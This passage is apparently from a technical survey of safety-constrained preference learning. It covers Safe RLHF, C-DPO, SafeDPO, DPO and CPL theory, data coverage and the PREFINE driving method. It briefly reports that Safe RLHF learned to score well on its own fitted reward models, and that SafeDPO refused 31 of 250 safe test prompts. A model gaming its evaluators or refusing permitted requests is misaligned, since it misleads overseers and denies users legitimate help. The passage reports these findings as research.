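In Safe RLHF, crowdworkers first label each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, which range from hate speech to financial crime. The crowdworkers then rank answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the labels together train a cost model $C$, with the loss

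$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C(y_1)-C(y_0))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\ell_1C(y_1))+\log\sigma(\ell_0C(y_0))\big]$$

Here $y_1$ is the answer that the judge found more harmful, and the label $\ell$ is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second part uses the same form to compare each answer with an imaginary answer on the boundary between harmful and harmless, which has a cost of 0. Harmful answers should have a cost above 0, and harmless answers a cost below 0.

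If the model assigns a cost of −2 to a harmless answer and 1 to a harmful one, the comparison part of the loss is 0.05 and the label part is 0.44. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the comparison part at 0.05 but raises the label part to 1.33, because the harmless answer now has a positive cost. Minimizing the label part therefore helps keep zero at the boundary between safe and unsafe answers.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. Five answers yield ten comparisons but only five labels, and in a small constructed case an answer labelled safe ends up with a positive cost. The counting argument seems overstated for the loss above, which includes both labels again for every pair, so five answers contribute 20 label terms. Some answers do still get a cost with the wrong sign. On test data, the cost model classified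 96 per cent of answers correctly in the first round of training, but only about 85 per cent in each of the next two.

The two teams also disagree about whether a cost model needs comparisons. The Safe RLHF team tried using a safety classifier's output as the cost, and harmlessness improved much less. Pandit and colleagues trained their cost model on labels alone and report that it matched about 92 per cent of human safety judgments. People preferred the resulting language model's answers about 60 per cent of the time. However, Pandit and colleagues also changed the training data and how they enforced the constraint, so the result does not isolate the effect of dropping comparisons.

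### The Lagrangian method

With both models fitted, the aim is to maximize reward while keeping cost within its limit. Safe RLHF would ideally require every answer to cost at most 0. Because that is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, it limits the average cost instead. It then turns the constrained problem into one without a constraint by adding a penalty:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lambda\ge0}\ \big[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda J_C(\theta)\big]$$

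$J_R$ is the average reward, and $J_C$ is the average cost minus the limit. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ sets how many units of reward the policy must gain to justify one more unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current $\lambda$ and updating $\lambda$ by the rule

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\lambda_kJ_C$$

With $\lambda=1$ and a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.04, an average cost 5 above the limit raises $\lambda$ to about 1.22, and an average cost 5 below the limit lowers it to about 0.82. The penalty thus grows while the policy violates the constraint and shrinks once the policy satisfies it. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the later rounds, which required the policy to be safer on average.

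The policy step uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that requires new answers from the model throughout training. Estimating $J_C$ also requires new answers, because $J_C$ measures the cost of the current policy.

The experiments started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and ran three rounds of collecting judgments, fitting the two models and training the policy. From the second round on, researchers also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of the final model's. In pairwise human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points (the scale used for chess ratings) in helpfulness and 238 in harmlessness.

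The team also replaced $\lambda$ with a fixed weight and tried seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one quality for the other, and even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjustable multiplier. This is good evidence that guessing the weight is risky, but it does not rule out a fixed weight that works, because the tested values were widely spaced and a multiplier that stabilizes is nearly a fixed weight.

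These methods do not guarantee a safe model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two related algorithms converge to a global optimum, both for continuing interactions and for single answers. These algorithms need no fitted reward model, but they are not offline methods because they collect new trajectories and new human preferences during training.

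### Constrained DPO

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) introduces constrained DPO (C-DPO), which keeps the multiplier but replaces PPO with DPO. C-DPO uses fitted reward and cost models to score every recorded answer by reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. The higher-scoring answer in each pair becomes the preferred one. For example, one answer might have a reward of 5 and a cost of 6, and another a reward of 3 and a cost of −2. The first, riskier answer is preferred when $\lambda$ is 0.1, because it scores 4.4 against 3.2, but the second is preferred when $\lambda$ is 0.4, because the scores become 2.6 and 3.8. After each round of DPO, the model writes four answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and their average cost determines whether $\lambda$ rises or falls.

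The method has a proof of strong duality, so the best value of $\lambda$ recovers the solution of the original constrained problem. The proof requires some policy to satisfy the constraint with strict inequality. It also treats the probability of each answer as freely adjustable, which a neural network does not allow.

The main test used Llama-2-7B, 2,000 prompts and five answers per prompt, with a cost limit of 0.

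| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO on helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| C-DPO, $\lambda=1$ | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| C-DPO, $\lambda=0.4$ | 4.26 | −0.58 |

C-DPO with $\lambda=0.4$ had the highest reward within the cost limit, while DPO on helpfulness alone made the model more harmful. But the costs of individual answers varied widely, so many answers can be harmful even when the average cost is just below zero. The comparison also favours C-DPO because the same fitted models supplied its training signal and the scores in the table. The Safe RLHF model also started from a different base model, Alpaca-7B.

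### SafeDPO

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, avoid fitted models and sampling altogether. They start with helpfulness comparisons and use the safety labels to edit them before running DPO:

- If the preferred answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both answers are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

In the serial-killer example, the judge prefers the complete answer for helpfulness, but the label reverses the pair, so training favours the refusal. When both answers are safe, training still favours the more helpful one. The method needs no harmlessness comparisons.

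Kim and colleagues return to the strict requirement that every answer must be safe and set the reward of every unsafe answer to minus infinity. DPO's formula for the optimal policy then gives unsafe answers zero probability and divides all the probability among safe answers according to their reward and reference probability. This works if the original rewards are bounded and the reference policy gives safe answers at least some minimum total probability for every prompt. Kim and colleagues consider the second condition mild, since a language model can always refuse.

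The paper then proves that DPO's loss on the edited pairs equals its loss under this altered reward. Under that reward, a safe answer is always preferred to an unsafe one, so swapping produces the right label. Comparisons between safe answers do not change, and pairs of unsafe answers have zero weight in the loss.

These results describe the best possible policy under the full loss, which a finite dataset may not determine. As in the three-response example, probability can move to answers that are missing from the data. Dropping pairs also means that an unsafe answer has no direct effect on training if it appears only beside other unsafe answers.

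SafeDPO adds one hyperparameter, a margin $\Delta$, to pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l-\Delta)\big]$$

As before, $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the rewards implied by the policy. The margin is zero for two safe answers. When one answer is safe and the other unsafe, the margin makes the updates that separate them larger and keeps them large for longer. At an implied gap of 3, the factor that scales each update is only 0.05 without a margin, but 0.999 with a margin of 10. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because an unsafe answer with zero probability already has an implied reward infinitely far below that of a safe one. In practice, training never reaches zero probability, so the margin does affect the trained model. Margins up to 20 kept answers safe, but a margin of 50 made the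 model less helpful.

The main experiments fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which includes safety labels and both kinds of comparison. Fitted models scored helpfulness and harmlessness. On the helpfulness scale, the reference model scores 0 and the model trained with DPO on helpfulness scores 10. A separate test, XSTest, contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill someone in a video game.

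| Training | Helpfulness | Harmless answers (%) | XSTest: harmless answers to unsafe prompts (%) | XSTest: refusals of safe prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 10.00 | 38.6 | 14.5 | 0 |
| DPO on helpfulness, only pairs with a safe preferred answer | 9.04 | 50.5 | 26.5 | 0.4 |
| DPO on harmlessness | 1.04 | 76.8 | 81.5 | 4 |
| SafeDPO | 4.86 | 97.2 | 100 | 12.4 |

DPO on harmlessness trains on comparisons of which answer is safer, without labels for whether each answer is safe. When both answers in a pair are unsafe, it trains the model towards the less harmful one. Almost a quarter of its answers were still harmful. Adding a label-based margin of 10 raised the share of harmless answers to 93.9 per cent, which suggests that the labels supply information that the comparisons lack. Filtering out pairs with an unsafe preferred answer was much less effective than SafeDPO,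 so it seems to matter that training also lowers the probability of unsafe answers that judges found helpful.

SafeDPO was safer but also more cautious. It refused 31 of the 250 safe XSTest prompts, while Safe RLHF refused 8. Safe RLHF gave harmless answers to 84.5 per cent of the unsafe prompts. In a human evaluation of 200 answers from each model, annotators judged 94.3 per cent of SafeDPO's answers safe, compared with 93.2 per cent of Safe RLHF's and 43 per cent of the reference model's. They judged about half of the answers from both SafeDPO and Safe RLHF helpful.

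The choice of evaluator can change the ranking. When Kim and colleagues scored the language models with reward and cost models very similar to those used to train Safe RLHF, Safe RLHF scored 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO 1.3. Safe RLHF did not keep that lead under other evaluators. It had apparently learned to score well on its own fitted models, the overoptimization described earlier.

### What logged trajectories can supply

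| Requirement | Safe RLHF | C-DPO | SafeDPO | Available from control logs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward (helpfulness) comparisons | Yes | To fit the reward model | Yes | Yes, if people compare recorded segments |
| Cost (harmlessness) comparisons | Yes | To fit the cost model | No | Yes, but at extra expense |
| Safety labels | Yes | To fit the cost model | Yes | Yes, if people label recorded segments |
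| Fitted reward and cost models | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but with errors |
| New outputs during training | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The last row shows why Safe RLHF and C-DPO can't be used unchanged. A language model can write a harmful answer in a laboratory without anyone acting on it, but measuring the cost of a car's current policy requires driving the car with that policy. Predictions from fitted models can replace those drives, as in the control version of Safe RLHF that Gong and colleagues use as a baseline, but the models' errors then carry over to the policy.

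Control researchers combine signals in different ways. Gong and colleagues use reward comparisons and safety labels, as SafeDPO does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) infers a cost function from cost comparisons and safety labels. Haroon and Fleming also collect cost comparisons and safety labels, but use the labels only for checking against the budget.

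Even perfect rankings and labels may not show whether a policy meets a budget on average cost. With a budget of 20, three drives costing 5, 10 and 30 have the same order and labels as three costing 5, 10 and 300, but the first set averages 15 and the second averages 105. SafeDPO avoids this problem by requiring every answer to be safe, which is possible for a language model because it can refuse any request. A car may be unable to meet that standard, since other drivers can cause even a careful driver to go over budget.

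SafeDPO has the fewest requirements and is the best match for the logs, but each of its pairs contains two answers to the same prompt, and logs usually contain only one action for each exact state.

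## What changes in the theory when actions form a sequence

A language model also acts in sequence, because it writes an answer one token at a time. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) rederives the DPO loss by treating each token, rather than the whole answer, as an action. The derivation shows that, in a sequential problem, DPO needs the two sequences to start in the same state and run to the end. The current state and action must also fully determine the next state. Logged driving can break each of these conditions.

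### Where the DPO derivation still holds

In the token-by-token version, a state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and an action is the next token. Adding that token to the text gives the next state. Each token has a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, and the judge compares answers by total reward, following the Bradley-Terry model. The policy maximizes total reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference policy, summed over the steps.

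Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest value of this objective that any policy can reach from state $s$ onward. For a one-step choice, it equals $\beta\log Z(x)$, the constant that cancelled in the original derivation. In a sequence, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

at every step. The right-hand side is the reward plus the change in optimal value. A token that earns nothing itself can therefore still become more probable, if it improves what can follow. When these equations are added up over $T$ steps, every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

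$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)} = R(\tau)+V^*(s_T)-V^*(s_0)$$

Nothing follows a finished answer, so $V^*(s_T)$ is zero. Two answers to the same prompt share a starting state, so $V^*(s_0)$ cancels in the difference between their total rewards, which then equals the difference between their summed log-ratios. Since the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, this gives the ordinary DPO loss.

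Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, DPO can learn the optimal policy for any per-token reward. In principle, a model can therefore learn from comparisons of whole answers which tokens made one answer better, a problem known as credit assignment. The researchers looked for signs of this in a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. They altered the summary of a post about a \$38,000 job offer so that it gave a salary of \$250,000 and a management position. The model's log-ratios changed noticeably at the false words and little elsewhere. This is encouraging, but it rests on a few examples that the researchers inspected by eye.

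### What is left over in driving

On a road, the same action can lead to different next states, and the policy must choose before it knows which will occur. The value $V^*(s_{t+1})$ in the step equation therefore becomes an average over possible next states. Let $L_t$ be the luck at step $t$, meaning the value of the state that actually followed minus that average. The sum is now

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)} = R(\tau)+V^*(s_T)-V^*(s_0)-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}L_t$$

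DPO still sets the difference in summed log-ratios equal to the difference in $R$, so any other term that does not cancel between the two drives becomes an error. The examples below use negative cost as the reward and omit the KL penalty from the values.

When two trajectories start in different states, the leftover term is the difference between their values of $V^*(s_0)$. Suppose the lowest achievable cost is 2 for a drive across an empty suburb and 12 for a drive across a city centre at rush hour. A careless suburban drive costs 8, which is 6 more than necessary, and a faultless city drive costs 12. A judge who compares total costs calls the suburban drive safer by 4, so DPO makes its careless actions more probable.

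When segments stop before the episode ends, the comparison between them still includes each segment's $V^*(s_T)$. For example, suppose two driving clips start at the same place. In the first, the car brakes late for a red light, at a cost of 1. In the second, it keeps its speed, and the clip ends just before the line with no cost yet. If even the best driving from that point would incur a cost of 9, comparing only the recorded costs would wrongly rank the second clip as better.

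Luck causes an error even when two complete drives start in the same state. In the next example, a car behind a lorry first either overtakes or waits, then completes the manoeuvre in the second step with no further choice. Waiting has a cost of 1 because the car is too close to the lorry.

| What happens | Chance, given the first action | Total cost | Expected cost of the first action | Effect of luck |
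|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtakes, and the road is clear | 70% | 0 | 3 | 3 better than expected |
| Overtakes, and meets an oncoming car | 30% | 10 | 3 | 7 worse than expected |
| Waits | 100% | 1 | 1 | None |

Overtaking has three times the expected cost of waiting. But a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model on total cost prefers a drive with lucky overtaking to a drive that waits 73 per cent of the time, and almost never prefers a drive with unlucky overtaking. Overall, overtaking wins 51 per cent of its comparisons with waiting. With $\beta=1$, DPO therefore multiplies the odds of overtaking by about 1.05, whereas the optimal policy would multiply them by 0.14.

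More data do not correct this, because each comparison records only which drive lost, not by how much. If meeting the oncoming car had a cost of 1,000 instead of 10, the expected cost of overtaking would be 300, but overtaking would still win 51 per cent of the comparisons. This is a serious weakness for safety training, where rare outcomes with very high costs matter most.

Fitting a separate cost model avoids all three errors in principle. This approach uses comparisons only to learn the cost of each step. Reinforcement learning then works out the consequences, averaging over clear roads and oncoming cars. DPO skips the reinforcement learning stage, so it doesn't do this averaging.

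### Contrastive Preference Learning

Another way to remove the leftover terms is to assume that people judge differently. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, assume that a judge compares segments by regret, the amount by which each action falls short of the best available behaviour. Regret is the negative of the optimal advantage

$$A^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V^*(s')]-V^*(s)$$

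where $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that gives later steps less weight. The two models of a judge differ only in what they add up:

$$P_{\text{sum}}(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{A}\gamma^t r-\sum_{B}\gamma^t r\Big),\qquad P_{\text{regret}}(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{A}\gamma^t A^*-\sum_{B}\gamma^t A^*\Big)$$

The advantage already subtracts the value of the current state, includes the value of what comes next, and uses an average over next states instead of the one that occurred. A judge of this kind would mark down the car that speeds towards the red light even if the clip ends too soon to show the result. In the overtaking example, the two actions differ in advantage by 2, so the judge would prefer overtaking only 12 per cent of the time, whether or not the road turned out to be clear.

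CPL, as the method is known, then uses the same link between policies and values as DPO. Its standard form rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied instead of for staying close to a reference policy. The optimal advantage then equals $\alpha\log\pi^*(a|s)$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of that preference for variety. Substituting the policy for the advantage gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a^+_t|s^+_t)-\sum_t\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a^-_t|s^-_t)\Big)\Big]$$

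with plus for the preferred segment and minus for the other. Training needs no reward model, no value function and no new interaction. If $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ replaces $\pi_\theta$, the loss becomes a multi-step version of DPO, and ordinary DPO is the case of one-step segments that start in the same state.

The assumption simplifies the loss but makes the judge's task harder. A judge watching a clip has to know how well the best driver would have done on that road and ignore how things turned out. Hejna and colleagues cite earlier work in which regret described people's choices better than summed reward did. If the judge instead adds up visible costs, which is how most benchmark experiments produce their labels, the leftover terms return.

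### Unlimited and limited data

The main theorem is that CPL recovers the optimal policy from unlimited comparisons if a judge follows the regret model exactly, the policy class can represent the solution, and the comparisons include every possible pair of segments. The proof starts from the fact that the loss reaches its minimum only when the policy predicts the right probability for every pair. Because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1, removing actions from a segment one at a time, starting with the last, then determines the advantage of every action.

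A second result is that CPL always learns the optimal policy for some reward function, however little data it has. This does not guarantee that the policy is safe, because every policy, even one that drives dangerously, is optimal for some reward function. One such function rewards each action by the logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to it.

With limited data, many policies fit equally well. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, where judges compared only the first two and preferred each equally often. Policies with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both minimise the loss, but the second usually takes the action that no one has judged. The three-response example has the same weakness, but it is harder to avoid in control because there are usually far more combinations of state and action than comparisons in the dataset.

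CPL gives the rejected segment less weight by multiplying its sum by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Raising the log-probabilities of both segments by the same amount then lowers the loss, so training favours policies that stay with recorded actions. In the example, with $\alpha=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the loss is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second. Without the down-weighting, both have a loss of 0.69. Hejna and colleagues also tried an imitation term like the one in RPO, but the down-weighting worked best in their experiments. They prove that it favours more probable recorded segments among comparisons with equal loss. RPO's theorem bounds how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one for one-step choices, but they prove no such bound for CPL.

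### The original CPL experiments

The main tests used six tasks from MetaWorld, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or picking an object from a bin. For each task, Hejna and colleagues recorded 2,500 episodes from policies that succeeded about half the time, and cut 64-step segments from them. They decided the comparisons between segments using advantage estimates from an agent trained until it always succeeded. They made two kinds of dataset, one with 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons, and one with 2,500 segments, each compared to all the others.

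When the policy received exact measurements of the scene, CPL outperformed earlier methods on five of the six tasks with the sparser comparisons, and it did better still with the denser ones. The strongest offline competitor, P-IQL, fits a reward function and then runs an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on it. When the policy received only camera images, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on a fifth with dense comparisons, but the two were about equal on most tasks with sparse ones. CPL also had fewer parameters (2.1 million against 9.6 million) and trained in less time (10.2 hours against 16.5).

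CPL also consistently did better than cloning only the best recorded episodes, which corresponds to cloning only the safe drives. However, the labels followed the same regret model that CPL assumes. These labels may have helped P-IQL too, since advantages make a very informative reward, but the tests do not show how well CPL would do with a judge who adds up rewards. The reported success rates come from the best stretch of each training run, and finding that stretch required running the policies in the simulator. The tasks also had no separate cost signal.

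A smaller test used 100 or 500 real human comparisons on simulated walking and hopping robots. A model trained on these comparisons to predict preferences then labelled many more pairs for CPL. CPL scored 109 on one hopping dataset, where P-IQL scored 89, but only 48 on one walking dataset, where P-IQL scored 72. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the person who labelled the walking data followed fixed rules that do not match the regret model.

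### Cost in place of reward

For safety training, the reward in these formulas becomes the negative of the cost. The algebra stays the same, but what the policy learns depends on how training assigns later costs to earlier actions.

Suppose a car is approaching a blind bend. Slowing down now has a total cost of 4, because the car behind is too close. Maintaining speed has no immediate cost, but at the bend the cost will be 2 if the driver brakes hard and 10 if not. A policy trained only on immediate cost would maintain speed. If the existing driver brakes hard at the bend half the time, maintaining speed has an expected cost of 6, so slowing down is safer.

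But if the best possible driver takes over after this action, the cost of keeping speed is only 2, and it becomes the safer choice. The regret model uses this second standard, because the optimal advantage is defined for optimal behaviour afterwards. Fine-tuning changes a policy only partly, and may leave it braking late at many bends. The advantage under the policy's own later behaviour would then better indicate whether an action is safe.

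A comparison between whole drives gives only indirect information about individual actions. The DPO loss pushes down the log-probability of every action in the less safe drive equally. If a drive has 200 steps and one is a reckless overtaking manoeuvre, the loss pushes the other 199 actions down just as hard. Many comparisons together can separate reckless actions from ordinary ones. Ordinary actions appear in both safer and less safe drives, so the pushes on them tend to cancel, while those on reckless actions accumulate. This works less well when there are few comparisons, or when the safer drives come from different roads and share few states with the less safe ones.

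### What happens to the reward

With cost in place of reward, the objective behind DPO becomes

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[C(\tau)]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This objective includes neither the task reward nor the budget. Training keeps moving the policy away from the reference policy to lower its cost, even after the policy is within budget, until the KL penalty outweighs the gain. The new policy keeps its reward only to the extent that it still behaves like the reference policy.

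Pinsker's inequality limits the change in average reward to at most the reward's full range multiplied by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where the KL divergence covers the whole trajectory. If the policy moves a fifty-fifty choice to 52 against 48 at each of 200 steps, the total divergence is 0.16, and the average reward could change by up to 28 per cent of its range. The actual loss may be much smaller, but even tiny changes at each step give only a loose guarantee over a long drive.

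Keeping a policy close to the reference policy can also work against safety. Never speeding adds 0.69 to the divergence at each step if the reference policy speeds half the time, and 4.6 if it speeds 99 per cent of the time. The penalty is therefore largest for departing from the reference policy's most consistent behaviour, even when that behaviour is unsafe.

On actions drawn from the reference policy, the average log-ratio is always negative once the new policy differs from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues use this fact to explain why preferred answers become less probable when developers have already fine-tuned the reference model on them. Similarly, if the reference policy is an exact clone of the safer drives, any change away from it makes those drives less probable on average. An imitation term directly opposes that change.

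### How small errors lead to unfamiliar states

A language model's bad answer to one prompt does not carry over to the next, but a car that steers slightly wrong starts its next step in a slightly different position. If the logs contain no examples from that position, the policy has not learned how to steer from there, and its next error may be larger.

Suppose a policy has a 1 per cent chance at each step of leaving the states that the logs cover, and cannot return once it has left. Over 100 steps, it has a 63 per cent chance of leaving and spends an average of about 37 steps in unfamiliar states. Over 200 steps, that average rises to about 114, roughly triple, although the drive is only twice as long. If each error affected only the step where it occurred, a 1 per cent error rate would affect only 1 step in 100 on average.

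This compounding weakens the argument from closeness. The divergence in the objective covers the states that the new policy visits, but the logs allow the two policies to be compared only in recorded states. A policy can look close to the reference on every logged drive and still behave quite differently once it has drifted. CPL's regulariser and the imitation term both make recorded actions more probable, which should make drifting rarer. But the policy can learn from them how to recover only if some of the recorded drivers had drifted and recovered.

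### Why coverage of whole trajectories is demanding

The guarantee for RPO required the data to cover the answers of the policy one hopes to match. The corresponding requirement can be very strict when each item is a whole trajectory, such as a recorded drive. The road and traffic contribute the same factor to a drive's probability under that policy and under the recorded drivers' policy, so the ratio of the two probabilities is the product of the action-probability ratios at each step. If the policy is 1.1 times as likely as the recorded drivers to take each action in a 100-step drive, it is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800, times as likely to produce that drive.

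Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, state the requirement exactly. For a candidate reward function $r$, let $\Delta_r$ be its error about the difference in reward between two trajectories. Their coverage coefficient is

$$C_r=\max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau^0\sim\pi,\ \tau^1\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[\Delta_r]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\tau^0\sim\mu_0,\ \tau^1\sim\mu_1}[\Delta_r^2]}}\right\}$$

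Here $\pi$ is the target policy, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the distributions that supplied the two trajectories in each recorded pair, and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is a distribution chosen for comparison, usually $\mu_1$. The coefficient is small if every reward function that is accurate on the recorded pairs is also accurate on the target policy's trajectories. The theorem requires the coefficient to be finite, and the number of comparisons needed grows with its square.

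With $\mu_{\text{ref}}=\mu_1$, that square is at most the highest ratio of a trajectory's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\mu_0$. It equals that ratio when the reward can be any function of the trajectory, so the drive above could require 13,800 times as many comparisons as perfect coverage would. Restricting the reward to a simpler class, such as linear functions, can greatly reduce that number. If the environment's dynamics are also unknown, the data must also cover the states and actions that matter for learning them.

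The guarantee applies to an algorithm that, like RPO, optimises against the least favourable reward function. Zhan and colleagues note that this is computationally hard in general. The bound also gets weaker when total rewards can differ widely, because a judge who almost always prefers the same trajectory reveals little about the size of the reward gap. With Bradley-Terry judgments and totals between 0 and 20, the relevant factor is about 485 million, and the number of comparisons needed also grows with the square of this factor.

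### Whether coverage of single steps is enough

Ordinary offline reinforcement learning, which records a reward at every step, can often work under a weaker condition. The data need only contain each state and action often enough at each step, regardless of how they combine into trajectories. Zhan and colleagues prove that this is not always enough when learning from comparisons between trajectories, even if the total reward is a sum over steps.

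In their counterexample, restated here in terms of cost, a car chooses the left or right lane at each of two steps. One lane costs 1 per step and the other costs nothing, but nobody knows which. Half the recorded drives go left then right, and the other half right then left. Each lane appears at each step in half the data, so single-step coverage is good. But every recorded drive has a total cost of exactly 1 whichever lane carries the cost, so it is impossible to tell which lane to stay in, however many drives are compared.

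Later papers disagree about how general this obstacle is. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still assumes coverage of whole trajectories and calls it essential, citing the result by Zhan and colleagues. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) reports that the amount of data DPO needs depends only on coverage of states and actions, which can be an exponential improvement. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) proves that covering only the best policy's states and actions is enough for a different algorithm that learns a reward model and a value function from trajectory comparisons.

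The results are compatible because they assume different data. Ren and Xie require both trajectories in every pair to be independent runs of one policy that chooses its action from the current state. Such a policy could not have produced the lane data. If it chose each lane half the time at each step, some drives would stay left throughout, and comparing those with left-then-right drives would show which lane is costly.

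However, two drivers with opposite habits could easily produce the lane data, and control logs, including DSRL, often pool runs from many policies. Always pairing a safe drive with an unsafe one also departs from independent sampling. The more favourable theorems therefore do not directly apply to most of the data researchers use, although real logs may be far more informative than the counterexample.

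Even under the favourable assumptions, learning from one judgment per trajectory requires more data as trajectories get longer. When each trajectory comes with its total reward, perhaps with noise, Ren and Xie show that the number of trajectories needed grows with the fourth power of their length, so drives twice as long require 16 times as many. They prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate. For comparisons, the leading rate is the same up to constants that depend on how the judge responds over the full range of possible totals.

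Yes-or-no labels can make learning much harder. Ren and Xie study a label that is positive only if every step succeeds, where the goal is to maximize the chance of complete success. In their hardest case, a learner needs on the order of $2^H$ trajectories of length $H$, even though nothing is random and single-step coverage is good. Almost every recorded trajectory fails somewhere, and the label does not show where. A safety label with a budget of zero has the same form, since one unsafe step makes the whole drive unsafe. Logs from a reasonably good driver should be easier to learn from, because they contain many safe drives.

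### Comparing actions instead of trajectories

Zhan and colleagues also analyse judgments between two actions in the same state, which require much weaker coverage. It is enough for the data to include the states that the optimal policy visits and the actions it takes there, as long as the alternatives shown to the judge range over all possible actions. The data need not contain whole trajectories like those of the optimal policy. The theorem also assumes a limit on how often the best action is only slightly better than another.

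The penalty for large totals also shrinks, because it depends on the largest advantage instead of the largest total reward. If advantages stay between −2 and 2, and $\kappa_A$ measures how much the Bradley-Terry curve flattens over that range, the factor is about 9.5, compared with 485 million for totals of up to 20.

But the judge must compare the two actions by everything that would follow from each if all later actions were optimal, including events that were never recorded. Ordinary driving logs don't contain these judgments, and in most states they record only one action.

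## PREFINE: turning trajectory labels into comparisons between actions

Driving logs record only one action at each state, so PREFINE, the method of Verma and colleagues, samples a second from the policy in training. The recorded action counts as better than the sampled one if it comes from a safe trajectory and as worse if it comes from an unsafe one, without anyone judging the pair. Because both actions share a state, the state-dependent constant in DPO's formula cancels, as it does for two answers to one prompt. This method turns one label on a whole drive into hundreds of comparisons between single actions, and many of those comparisons may be wrong.

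### The reference policy and the data

The reference policy in the experiments is cloned from the high-reward trajectories in a DSRL dataset, regardless of their cost. It therefore performs the task well but far exceeds the cost budget. PREFINE can also start from other trained, differentiable policies.

Verma and colleagues take 100 high-reward trajectories from those under the cost budget and 20 from those over it, apparently chosen from the 100 with the highest cost. They keep the unsafe set small because unsafe driving data are hard to collect in reality.

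| Task | Mean cost, safe set | Mean cost, unsafe set | Mean reward, safe set | Mean reward, unsafe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 23 | 222 | 2,416 | 2,418 |
| Walker2d (walking robot) | 10 | 273 | 2,662 | 2,648 |
| Hopper (hopping robot) | 26 | 225 | 1,617 | 1,157 |
| BallRun (rolling ball) | 7 | 75 | 276 | 1,022 |

On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the safe trajectories earn about as much reward as the unsafe ones, so a policy can learn from them to be safe without becoming slow. On BallRun, the unsafe trajectories earn almost four times as much, so a policy that copies the safe ones must give up reward. For CarRun, the paper lists the same mean cost, 34.84, for both sets. This must be an error, since one set is below the cost budget and the other is above it.

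The safe trajectories come from the reference policy in the formal problem statement, but from DSRL's mixture of controllers in the experiments. The experimental trajectories therefore show how more careful controllers behaved, which may be unlike anything the reference policy does.

### The loss and the algorithm

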